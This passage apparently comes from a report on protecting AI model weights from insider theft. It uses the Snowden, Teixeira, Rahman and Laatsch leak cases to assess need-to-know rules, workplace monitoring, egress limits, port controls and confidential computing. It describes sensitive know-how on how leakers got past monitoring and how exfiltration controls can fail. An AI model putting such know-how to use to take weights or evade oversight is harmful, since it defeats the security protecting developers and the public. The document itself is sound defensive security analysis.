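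Snowden said that he wanted to inform the public about surveillance. He said his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified to Congress. The House Intelligence Committee points out that the bulk downloads had started eight months earlier. It also found that the great majority of the documents concerned military and intelligence matters and had nothing to do with privacy. Snowden claimed that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this.

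Snowden also argued that contractors like him had too little protection to raise concerns through official channels. The committee replied that he could have gone to Congress and that Defense Department rules protected him from retaliation. It conceded that the main whistleblower law for intelligence staff did not explicitly ban reprisals. Some consequences of his disclosures support his case. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, the subject of Greenwald's first article, and Congress ended the programme that year.

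### Assessing the harm from Snowden's leak

In the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), the committee's Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, called Snowden a traitor, and its senior Democrat, Adam Schiff, called the damage from the leak profound. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently rejected the committee's conclusions.

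The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents and identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight of them concerned military capabilities, and American troops would be in more danger if Russia or China had the information. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small share of the documents. The House Intelligence Committee estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage and would eventually spend billions. It also reported that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow, though he insists he has not shared the full collection with anyone.

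The published text conceals most of the committee's concrete examples of harm, so outsiders can't judge how serious the harm was. The Defense Department's findings are also conditional, because they describe what an adversary could do with documents it may not have. Some damage is still very likely, because an agency that can't tell which of its methods an adversary knows has to spend money replacing them, even if the adversary never received the documents.

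Neither Manning nor Snowden appears to have acted for money. Wilder (2017) argues in *Why Spy Now?*, an article in a CIA journal, that people spy or leak when a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity come together, and that the internet has changed opportunity the most. A person with secrets no longer has to find a foreign intelligence officer, because websites invite leaks and make them easy. An AI researcher who believed that everyone should have access to a powerful model wouldn't need such a website to publish the weights.

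### Reforms before and after Snowden

Manning's leak led to the first large reform. In 2011 President Obama issued Executive Order 13587, which, as Herbig explains, required every federal agency to develop an insider threat programme to audit and monitor how its staff used government computers. Such programmes rely on user activity monitoring, which was still far from complete when Snowden began his downloads in 2012. Congress later told the intelligence agencies to apply the insider threat standards fully on their TS/SCI networks by October 2014.

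After Snowden's leak, Congress directed the NSA to adopt a two-person rule for its most powerful systems administrators. The NSA also drew up its own programme, Secure the Net, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes as 40 initiatives to tighten data controls and improve user monitoring. The NSA's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

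The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven initiatives that it considered especially important for controlling privileged access:

| Initiative | Finding in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| Create a new system of access levels for administrators | Done |
| Count the systems administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require administrators to pass two-stage authentication | Partly done |
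| Use technology to monitor privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done effectively |

Data transfer agents are staff with permission to move data on or off a network using removable media. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many it had, because its manually kept list had become corrupted. It also did not know how many privileged users it had. It had counted them on a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce.

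In 2013 the NSA removed privileged access from some users and made them reapply. In 2014 it required everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to submit a request. It treated both steps as reductions, although it had no reliable earlier figures for comparison. The number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to reapply, and the number of data transfer agents also grew over the following year.

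The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. A rule against entering server rooms alone makes unlocked racks less of a risk, but the NSA had only partly implemented that rule too.

The NSA's reply was reasonable in some respects. It said it had acted urgently after an unforeseen crisis, and that no measures could remove all insider risk. It called its progress "a good news story". The auditors chose high-risk initiatives and visited only four sites, so their results do not measure the whole programme. Even so, three years after the largest leak in its history, a wealthy and highly motivated agency had more people with privileged access than when it started counting properly. Its networks needed people to run them, and each request for access probably seemed reasonable on its own.

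### Need-to-know rules for model weights

If an AI laboratory forbade its staff to copy weights, as the army forbade Manning to misuse the SIPRNet, anyone whose account could read the files could still break the rule. A clearance and a nondisclosure agreement would make the penalty more frightening, but Manning had signed two nondisclosure agreements and still copied the cables.

A rule that the system enforces gives much better protection. Most staff need to use a model but have no reason to hold a copy. They could send it questions through a protected server that returned only the answers, and their accounts would have no permission to read the weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need closer access, but many could submit code to run beside the weights and receive only the results.

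This limit would be easier to set for weights than for intelligence reports. An analyst can't know in advance which reports will be useful, so a strict limit may keep an important one from them. Hardly any researchers need a complete copy of the weights on a personal computer, and a laboratory could refuse all such requests with little harm to its work. Need-to-know rules may therefore work better for weights than they did for the cables. They would protect algorithmic insights less well, because researchers have to share those to build on one another's work.

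That still leaves the administrators who maintain the servers, manage the encryption keys and set account permissions. One of them could remove the restrictions on everyone else, or copy the weights using their own access. Two-party authorisation, which some AI companies already use for access to weights, would make this harder if the software enforced it. It would fail if colleagues approved each other's requests out of habit, much as Snowden's co-workers reportedly handed over their credentials.

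A laboratory should therefore keep this group as small as it can and check its membership often. At any time, it should be able to list everyone who can read the weights or change others' permission to read them. In June 2013 the NSA could not have produced a reliable list of the privileged users on its networks.

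## Workplace monitoring, ignored warnings and the Discord leaks

The administrator who asked Snowden about his overfull drive got a plausible answer, and the matter seems to have ended there. An insider-threat programme is supposed to collect observations like this and compare them with computer records, so that someone who can see all the evidence decides whether to act. American agencies had been running such programmes for years when Jack Teixeira began posting intelligence on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. His superiors noticed him with material he didn't need at least three times in under five months, but he kept his access.

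### What an insider-threat programme does

Obama's order after Manning's leak required insider threat programmes, and national standards issued in 2012 set out the minimum each must contain. A senior official is in charge of each programme. Analysts in a central office, often called a hub, can draw on personnel files, security records, counterintelligence reports and computer logs, which different departments would otherwise hold separately.

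Some of the information comes from user activity monitoring software, which on a classified network can record a person's keystrokes, take screenshots, and keep copies of messages and of files the person opens or moves. No agency has enough staff to review all of this, so analysts set triggers, such as a large print job at night or a search for a subject outside the person's field. When a trigger goes off, an analyst checks what the person was doing and looks for an innocent explanation.

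Workplace monitoring also relies on colleagues and supervisors. Cleared staff must report certain behaviour to security officials, including breaches of the rules on classified material. A person sitting nearby can see things that software can't, such as someone copying from a screen onto paper.

If a case seems serious, the hub can bring in counterintelligence investigators or the FBI. The person's organisation can also suspend their access immediately, without waiting for officials to decide whether to revoke the clearance. For an AI laboratory, a quick suspension would matter more than a later revocation, because the employee could copy the weights during the review.

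### Teixeira's clearance and his job

According to prosecutors' court filings, Teixeira's high school suspended him in March 2018, when he was 16, after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and make racial threats. Local police turned down his application for a firearms card because of the remarks. His lawyers replied that the school had let him return after a psychiatric evaluation, and that the Air National Guard knew about the incident when it enlisted him and when he got his clearance.

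If the lawyers are right, screening found the warning sign and officials decided that it did not disqualify him. That decision was defensible, given his age at the time and how poorly threats at school predict leaking documents. The Air Force inspector general, who investigated the unit after the leak, reported that nobody had told the unit's leaders about the concerns from his clearance process. If they had known, they might have reacted faster to what they saw later.

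Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and joined the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* describes his main duty as maintaining and troubleshooting the classified workstations that other members of the wing used. This work required a TS/SCI clearance, which he received in 2021. Like Snowden, he had a support job that required him to handle the computers but gave him no reason to read the intelligence on them.

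Teixeira's account let him search for classified documents unrelated to his duties, and he made hundreds of such searches. His wing also blurred the limits of his job by having support staff attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general criticised this practice. The briefings went well beyond what the technicians needed to know and made it harder for anyone to question a technician's interest in intelligence.

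Supervision was weakest at night. About three people might be on duty, mainly to answer telephones and look after the building, and one of them could be alone for hours. According to the inspector general, the unit had no controls to monitor what people printed.

### Three warnings in five months

Prosecutors later filed three memoranda that Teixeira's superiors had written about his behaviour:

| Date of the incident | What superiors saw | What they did |
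|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | He took notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket | Told him to stop taking notes on intelligence |
| 25 October 2022 | He asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and seemed to be ignoring the earlier instruction | Told him to stop his "deep dives" and offered him the chance to explore retraining for an intelligence job |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence unrelated to his job on a Top Secret network | Recorded it in a memorandum dated 4 February |

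After the September incident, nobody checked what the note said or made sure that he destroyed it. The offer of retraining in October suggests that his superiors thought he was a keen young airman in the wrong job. That view was understandable, since most people who read more than they need to are probably just curious. But it relied on his own account of himself, when the computer logs could have shown how much he was searching for.

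The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* announced the inspector general's findings in December 2023. They refer to as many as four such incidents. Some people in the unit knew about only one. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld the details from security officials because they feared the officials might "overreact". Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing anything. The supervisors did know that he was looking for intelligence he didn't need, which the rules also required them to report.

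### From a chat group to an arrest

The Justice Department dates Teixeira's first posts to around January 2022, while the inspector general dates them to February. At first he typed out the contents of documents. Later he posted photographs of hundreds of pages, nearly all still carrying their classification markings. They covered subjects such as the war in Ukraine, including troop movements on a particular date. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said Teixeira was trying to impress anonymous friends on the internet.

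According to an FBI affidavit, a member of the chat group told agents that Teixeira had become worried about being caught transcribing documents at work, so he started taking them home and photographing them there. This account is second-hand, but it fits the dates, because the photographs began around January 2023, after two warnings. If it is accurate, Teixeira learned from the warnings which of his habits people had noticed, and he switched to a method that took more material out of the building.

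The people who read his posts didn't report him either. The leak came to light because a member of the group began reposting some of the images elsewhere in late February 2023, and they gradually spread to larger sites. On 6 April the *New York Times* reported that secret documents were circulating online. That day, according to the affidavit, Teixeira used his government computer to search classified reporting for the word "leak".

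After that, the investigation took a week. FBI agents interviewed a member of the chat group on 10 April. Two days later, Discord gave them billing records with Teixeira's name and home address. Government logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents in February, about a day before another user reposted its contents. Journalists were also close to identifying him. Agents arrested him at home in North Dighton, Massachusetts, on 13 April, about 15 months after his first posts. He had already destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and urged his online friends to do the same.

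Jack Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of retaining and transmitting national defence information. In November a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to 15 years in prison. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*, the judge told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him. He had also agreed to resolve separate military charges of obstructing justice and disobeying an order.

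The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. The two most senior, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, were Colonel Sean Riley, who lost command of the wing, and Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led its intelligence group and received administrative action over the unit's culture and compliance with policy. The Air Force also took the group off its mission, and other units were still carrying it out eight months later, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

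### Where existing rules could have stopped him

Refusing Teixeira a clearance would have prevented the leak, but nothing in the rules clearly required a refusal.

The need-to-know rule should have applied from Teixeira's first search. If the network had blocked technicians' accounts from searching intelligence reports, he could still have repaired workstations but would have had far less to post. The inspector general found that the unit had inconsistent definitions of need-to-know and conflicting guidance on who could use classified systems, so a supervisor trying to enforce the rule could not have been sure what it required.

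The duty to report was clearer, and the first documented chance to act on it came in September 2022. The Air Force concluded that if any of the people who knew more about Jack Teixeira's activities had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted his access and alerted the authorities, which would have shortened the leak by several months. A report in mid-September could have ended his access before he started posting photographs and almost seven months before his arrest.

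It would still have come about eight months after his first posts, far too late to protect a model's weights.

User activity monitoring had the best chance of catching him earlier, because his searches left a record from the beginning. Investigators used such records within days of learning about the leak, but public accounts describe no automated alert that led anyone to act before then. An alert for technicians who repeatedly search intelligence reports would have been simple to define. But someone would have had to decide in advance that such searches were suspicious, and this unit was inviting its technicians to intelligence briefings.

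### Faster arrests: Rahman, Laatsch and Zhao

Asif Rahman, the next well-known leaker, was caught much faster. He had worked for the CIA since 2016 and held a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. On 17 October 2024 he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran, took them out of the building, photographed them and sent them to unauthorized people. The documents were on social media by the next day. A grand jury indicted him on 7 November, and the FBI arrested him on 12 November, 26 days after he printed the documents.

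The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* praises the urgency of the investigation but doesn't explain how it identified the analyst. Print logs were an obvious place to start, since few people are likely to have printed both documents. He deleted work from his Top Secret workstation to cover his tracks, but he was still caught.

Rahman had also been printing other classified documents during 2024 and passing them to several people, but nobody arrested him for those disclosures at the time. The fast investigation began when two documents appeared in public and investigators knew exactly what to look for in the logs. For months before that, the same logs apparently had not led to him. If a foreign intelligence service received stolen weights, investigators would have no such lead.

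Rahman received a much lighter sentence than Teixeira. The Intercept (2025) reports that the judge sentenced Rahman to three years and one month, rejecting the government's request for a far longer term. Sentences for leaking Top Secret documents can vary greatly, which matters to anyone hoping that prison will deter insiders.

Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and was an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, which is supposed to catch people like Rahman. In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it secrets. The sender wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values. An FBI agent posing as an official of that government began corresponding with him.

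According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*, Laatsch copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the notes out over about three days. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with typed-up versions in a park in northern Virginia, where the FBI collected it. He then asked for citizenship of the other country. Between 15 and 27 May he copied out more pages while logged in to his classified workstation, folded them and hid them in his clothing. Agents arrested him on 29 May, when he tried to hand over the second batch.

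Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He faces up to life in prison and is due to be sentenced in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

The FBI contained this case well, and the real foreign government received none of the material Laatsch left in the park. But the lead came from a tip about an email, and according to the published account, the agency's monitoring played no part in finding him. It also helped that Laatsch approached a friendly government, because a hostile one would have been less likely to let the FBI learn of the offer. Pen and paper suited someone who worked around computer monitoring, because software that records file transfers does not capture handwritten notes.

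His job raises the problem that people who run a monitoring system may learn which actions trigger an alert, who reads the alerts and what nobody checks. Some may also be able to change the settings. Hiring more monitoring staff would make this problem worse. An AI laboratory would have to monitor these staff too, ideally through a separate team with its own copy of the logs.

A 2026 conviction is less informative. Seck (2026), in *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*, reports that Sergeant Jian Zhao admitted conspiring to transfer sensitive defence information and faces up to 10 years in prison. The original charges dated the start of the plot to about July 2024, and agents arrested Zhao in March 2025, about eight months later. He was caught sooner than Teixeira, but this supports workplace monitoring only if monitoring exposed him.

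| | First known act | What exposed it | Time to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira | First posts, about January 2022 | The documents spread online | About 15 months |
| Rahman | Printing the Israel documents, 17 October 2024 | The documents appeared online | 26 days, but months after other leaks |
| Laatsch | Emailed offer, by March 2025 | A tip to the FBI | About two to three months, under FBI watch |

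Laatsch's figure overstates the delay in detecting him, because the FBI knew about the offer from March and used the time to gather evidence.

### False alarms

Monitoring covers all staff, and nearly all of them are honest, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A laboratory with 500 staff who each work 250 days a year would have 125,000 working days to check. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would face 1,250 false alarms a year, or five every working day. At 0.1 percent they would face one every two working days, which a small team could investigate properly. An overloaded team is more likely to accept the first plausible explanation, and insiders with support jobs can usually offer one.

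The false alarm rate depends heavily on what the software looks for. Unusual reading habits are common among intelligence analysts and even more common among researchers, so a trigger based on them would go off constantly. A trigger for copying a full set of weights to an unapproved machine would rarely affect honest staff, and it would be useful provided it stopped the copying rather than only reporting it afterward.

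Even without monitoring software, government security offices deal with many minor incidents. PERSEREC's study of Defense Department records for fiscal year 2022 included 42,962 people whose cases involved a security incident. Convictions for theft are rare, so most of those incidents presumably had nothing to do with theft, but officials have to review them to find the few that do.

The same study, summarised in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, found weak but statistically significant links between people's race or gender and how officials handled their cases, including the likelihood of adverse action. The study didn't test user activity monitoring, and the links don't prove bias. They are still a reason for an AI laboratory with staff from many countries to check whether some groups come under suspicion more readily than others, particularly if it wants those staff to report what they see.

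### Why colleagues stay silent

PERSEREC has studied reluctance to report colleagues for more than 20 years. Its 2003 report on supervisors and coworkers found that they were willing to report what looked like espionage, but much less willing to report a colleague's drinking, debts or emotional problems. They often saw no connection between these problems and security, and they did not want to damage someone's career over a private difficulty. In a 2005 follow-up, PERSEREC tried to solve this by listing a few specific behaviours that people should always report.

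The centre returned to the subject in 2019 with one study on getting supervisors to report more and another on how much goes unreported. Underreporting is hard to measure because nobody records what people decide not to mention. For events such as arrests, researchers can estimate it by comparing the number reported with the number they would expect in a similar population. That method doesn't work for behaviour such as pocketing a note, because nobody knows how often honest people do it.

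Teixeira's case fits this research only partly. Taking notes on intelligence and ignoring an order to stop are clearly security matters, so his colleagues could not have mistaken them for private troubles. But their fear of the consequences does fit. People who believe that any report will trigger an investigation that could end a young colleague's career will tend to handle the problem themselves. A clearer list of behaviours to report would not change that, but a milder first response might. For example, the organisation could suspend one permission for a few days while someone checks the logs, and leave no mark on the person's record if the explanation holds up.

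People also hide their own problems. PERSEREC estimates that between 50 and 80 percent of military personnel who need mental health support do not use the help available. Fear of losing a clearance is only one possible reason, but the centre has studied barriers to seeking help among cleared staff since at least 2002. Monitoring could deter more employees from seeking help if they assume that everything they reveal will end up in a security file. The programme would then miss some of the personal crises it most needs to detect.

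It's harder to say how badly monitoring damages trust. Cleared staff accept it as a condition of their work, but many AI researchers are used to open discussion and could easily find another job. Some would resent having their screens recorded and might leave, and a few might become the disgruntled insiders the programme is meant to catch. Limiting the closest monitoring to people who can access the weights would reduce the damage and give analysts fewer alarms to investigate.

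Punishing people who stay silent has mixed effects too. After the Otis case, supervisors in the Air National Guard know that ignoring a warning sign can end a career. But the memoranda that Teixeira's superiors wrote also became evidence of how much the unit had known. A cautious supervisor could decide to report everything, which would swamp the security office, or to put nothing in writing.

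## File size, removable media and limits on outgoing data

Asif Rahman carried two printed documents out of his workplace, and Nathan Laatsch hid pages of handwritten notes in his clothing. Nobody could steal a large AI model on paper, because its weights fill a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more and a thief needs nearly all of them. The thief would have to send them over the network or carry them out on a storage device. A laboratory can slow its outgoing connections so that a theft over the network would take months. Storage devices are harder to guard against, because one that holds a terabyte can fit in a pocket.

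### Why weights are harder to take than documents

Most stolen documents are useful on their own. If the army had caught Manning halfway through copying the diplomatic cables, she would still have had more than 100,000 of them. Weights are different because a model passes text through a long series of layers, each with its own weights, and every layer works on the result of the one before. If a large part of the file is missing, the model produces nonsense. Interrupting a theft of weights halfway would therefore prevent most of the damage.

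Few people need to read the weights file, so a laboratory can deny most of its staff access to it. The model's architecture is harder to protect, as RAND points out. It is a much smaller piece of information, many researchers and engineers need to know it, and one of them could memorize it and take it out that way. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

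The size of the file depends on how many weights (also called parameters) the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one:

Size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's file size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. One trillion parameters therefore take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits. The largest models seem to take up at least 1 terabyte. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights run to terabytes, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions "multi-terabyte model weights". One terabyte is thus a cautious figure for estimating how long a theft would take.

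The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |

A single server in a data centre often has a 10-gigabit connection, while 100 megabits is closer to home broadband. The transfer times apply only if the thief has the whole connection. A 3-terabyte model would take three times as long as a 1-terabyte model.

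### Capping what leaves a data centre

An egress limit slows the outgoing connection so that large files take longer to copy out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on data leaving the secure computing environments that hold the weights. The company had these limits in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Because they apply at the boundary, the chips inside can still exchange data at full speed. Security systems can also block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The limits were among more than 100 security controls Anthropic added at the time, and the company described them as more experimental than the rest.

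Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the limits. The company expects them to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Introducing the limits also required Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

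Slowing outgoing data helps only if someone is monitoring it. At 10 gigabits a second, a 1-terabyte copy could be complete before an analyst had read the alert. At 100 megabits, staff would have most of a day to investigate. At 1 megabit they would have three months, but Snowden went undetected for almost 11 months after his first bulk download, and Teixeira posted intelligence for about 15 months before his arrest. To make the transfer last 15 months, a laboratory would have to limit outgoing data to about 0.2 megabits a second.

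A laboratory has a clearer signal to watch for than those agencies had, because there are few innocent explanations if the machines that hold the weights steadily send data to an unfamiliar destination. At 1 megabit a second, no more than about 11 gigabytes can leave in a day, and software can compare the amount that leaves with the amount users should have received.

Limiting the total amount of outgoing data gives a firmer guarantee than limiting the transfer speed. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, if a data centre lets out only 10 gigabytes, an attacker can't steal more than that by any method. That is 1 percent of a 1-terabyte model. The guarantee holds even if nobody recognises the attack, but it covers only data that leaves over the network.

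### Traffic that has to get through

A server that answers users must always allow some outgoing data, and how much depends on how many people use it.

An English word and the space after it take up about 6 bytes, so a 1-megabit connection carries roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for about 2,000 researchers to receive answers at once at 10 words a second each. A public service with a million people receiving answers at once would need about 480 megabits a second, and at that speed 1 terabyte could leave in under five hours. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off the users' answers and attract attention quickly. Even so, a limit that strongly protects an internal research model protects a popular product much less. Sending images, or running AI agents that write long programs, would require even more capacity.

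This difference may explain some of what RAND describes as a heated debate among its experts, since each side could be right about a different kind of system. Some thought limits on output were incredibly useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Laboratories can reduce the conflict by compressing the answers they send. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that developers could set stricter limits without cutting users off, because text generally compresses much better than weights. The paper also proposes giving the most capable models the strictest limits. Such a model would answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the user. The weaker model would be easier to steal, but losing it would matter less.

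Model weights can be compressed, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, so a limit on outgoing data based on the full file size would be too high.

Some legitimate transfers are as large as a theft would be. When a developer starts running a model in a new data centre, it has to send all the weights there, so somebody must have the authority to lift the limit. An insider with that authority could misuse it, and staff who often see large approved transfers may stop questioning them. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

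Two-party authorisation is the obvious safeguard. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Further controls prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. RAND warns that a thief can take a less protected copy, so these controls have to cover every copy.

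### Limits built into hardware

An administrator may be able to change a limit that exists only in software, so RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output among its requirements for SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the next level, SL5, and covers the measures that take longest to prepare. It is a preliminary draft, developed with government specialists and security staff from AI companies.

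Under the draft, a laboratory would keep the weights in isolated zones called weight enclaves, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap the speed of outgoing data, so the cap would hold even if an attack went unnoticed. To work within a low cap, the laboratory could move the systems that need the most data into the enclave. It could also send out final answers without the model's intermediate reasoning, or combine the results of experiments before releasing them.

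Limiting outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it does not hold. A model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 30 gigabytes, which could be sent out in under three days at a limit of 1 megabit per second. In 2024 RAND expected frontier models to keep growing substantially. If developers instead learn to make small models as capable as today's largest ones, file size will protect the weights much less.

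A strict cap could also hinder developers who want to train one model across several data centres, which means moving large amounts of data between them. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites and requires any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, and they have not decided how low the cap should be.

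In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. It plans to start running models for use in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on matching physical security because the company prioritised other work. It has since added data centre security to its goals because it is building more of its own data centres.

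### Carrying data out of the building

Network limits do not stop someone from carrying the file out on a portable drive. A small drive can hold a terabyte, and copying that much to it at 10 gigabits a second would take 13 minutes, the same as sending it over a network at that speed.

Removing material by hand is also the more common method in the known cases. In PERSEREC's study of 83 offenders, Jaros and colleagues could establish how 45 of them got material out:

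| Method | Offenders, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Hid it in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag | 17 |
| Sent it by email or fax | 10 |
| Memorised it | 10 |
| Hid it on their body or in their clothes | 7 |
| Misused a courier card | 4 |

The numbers add up to 48, so some offenders must have used more than one method. A courier card authorises its holder to carry classified material between sites. The method is unknown for the other 38 offenders, and many of the thefts took place before large portable drives existed, so the proportions might be different today. Nobody could memorise or fax a model's weights, but people could still hide a drive in a bag or misuse their authority to transport one.

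Brian Regan, an Air Force sergeant who worked for the agency that runs American spy satellites, stole more than 20,000 pages and carried them out in his gym bag. He must have made many trips, and each one gave guards a chance to look in the bag. At about 3,000 characters a page, he took roughly 60 megabytes of plain text, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of a 1-terabyte model. At that density, the model would fill more than 300 million printed pages.

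Harold Martin, a government contractor arrested in August 2016, took far more. He allegedly removed 50 terabytes over two decades, on paper and in digital form, and kept it in his home, his car and his shed. If that figure is right, he averaged about 7 gigabytes a day, though the pace was surely uneven because 1990s drives held very little by later standards. Jaros and colleagues quote a former employee who thought Disneyland had more physical security checks.

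Martin's case is more worrying for an AI laboratory because the alleged amount of data would be enough for dozens of copies of a large model. It doesn't prove that he could have taken a single terabyte-sized file unnoticed, because he built up his collection over two decades and an agency could have closely watched a file that unusually large.

### Ports and searches

The simplest way to keep weights off a personal drive is to prevent anyone from connecting one. Port controls do this in software, by blocking unapproved devices, or physically, by removing or sealing the sockets. RAND's SL4 bans unauthorised devices, and its SL5 disables most means of communication at the hardware level. Thiergart and colleagues also propose removing or disabling the wireless components of all equipment near the weights, since a device can connect without a socket.

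An administrator may be able to turn off software port controls, just as with software limits on outgoing data. Physically sealing the ports helps, but technicians still have to open machines to replace broken parts, including the disks that store the weights. A laboratory therefore needs to control repairs as strictly as it controls access to the files, and to track every disk until it is destroyed.

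After the Walker spy case, the defense secretary set up a commission, which recommended in 1985 that guards be able to search briefcases and similar belongings at the entrances and exits of all military sites. The Defense Department did not adopt the recommendation, presumably because it was impractical. More than 25,000 people pass in and out of the Pentagon alone every day. Jaros and colleagues suggest random inspections instead, along with fewer places where staff can print or copy critical material.

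Random inspections work much better against repeated thefts than against a single one. Suppose guards search one in ten people who leave and always find what they are looking for. Someone who carries out documents on 100 days will almost certainly be caught, but someone who needs only one trip has a 90 percent chance of getting through. Regan's method would have been very risky under such a system. To protect weights, guards would have to search everyone who leaves the area where a copy could be made.

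Searching people as they leave is more practical than it was at the Pentagon, since so few people need to enter. If 20 people each leave the area four times a day, guards have to do 80 searches a day. Guards can easily miss a small drive, so searching people on the way in is just as important. Someone without a drive has nothing to copy the weights onto. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also require interlocking doors at every entrance and two authorised people inside at all times. A colleague in the room might notice someone opening a server, which a guard at the door could not see.

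The draft's rule on physical media creates a new risk. If large files have to travel between sites on drives, complete copies of the model will regularly leave the building with permission, and a search won't help because the courier is supposed to have the drive. The four offenders who misused courier cards had this kind of permission. Encryption protects such a drive as long as the courier can't get the key.

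### Encryption and chips that keep the weights unreadable

Encryption makes the weights unusable without a key. This protects them if a technician removes a disk or a courier keeps a drive. But a model can't normally run on encrypted weights, so an ordinary server has to decrypt them first. Anyone with full control of that server may then be able to copy the decrypted weights.

Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem by letting only the AI chip see the readable weights. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, it works roughly as follows:

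1. The weights arrive at the server in encrypted form, and the server has no key to read them.
2. The AI chip proves that it is genuine and running approved software, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory and decrypts the weights inside itself.
4. It encrypts the data again before the server can reach any of it.

If the weights are encrypted, an administrator could copy the whole file, carry it home and still be unable to run the model. The key is tiny, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect it, and the laboratory has to keep it in hardware that uses the key without revealing it. File size still adds protection, because a thief who got the key would also need to remove a very large file.

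RAND's experts disagreed about many of the stricter measures but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's ordinary processor, when the AI chip alone should control it. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, which matter most when the thief is an insider who works in the data centre. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them by the end of the decade has to persuade chip makers to start work now.

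Even a perfect chip would run any software the laboratory had approved, so someone who could get a harmful program approved would not need to break the encryption. The draft therefore bans people from writing and running code interactively inside the enclaves, and requires the laboratory to test and digitally sign every program before it runs. Sensitive operations on weights or keys would need two people, and the laboratory could divide a secret between them so that neither had all of it. This reduces the number of people who could steal the weights alone, but two people could still steal them together.

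### Which insiders file size stops

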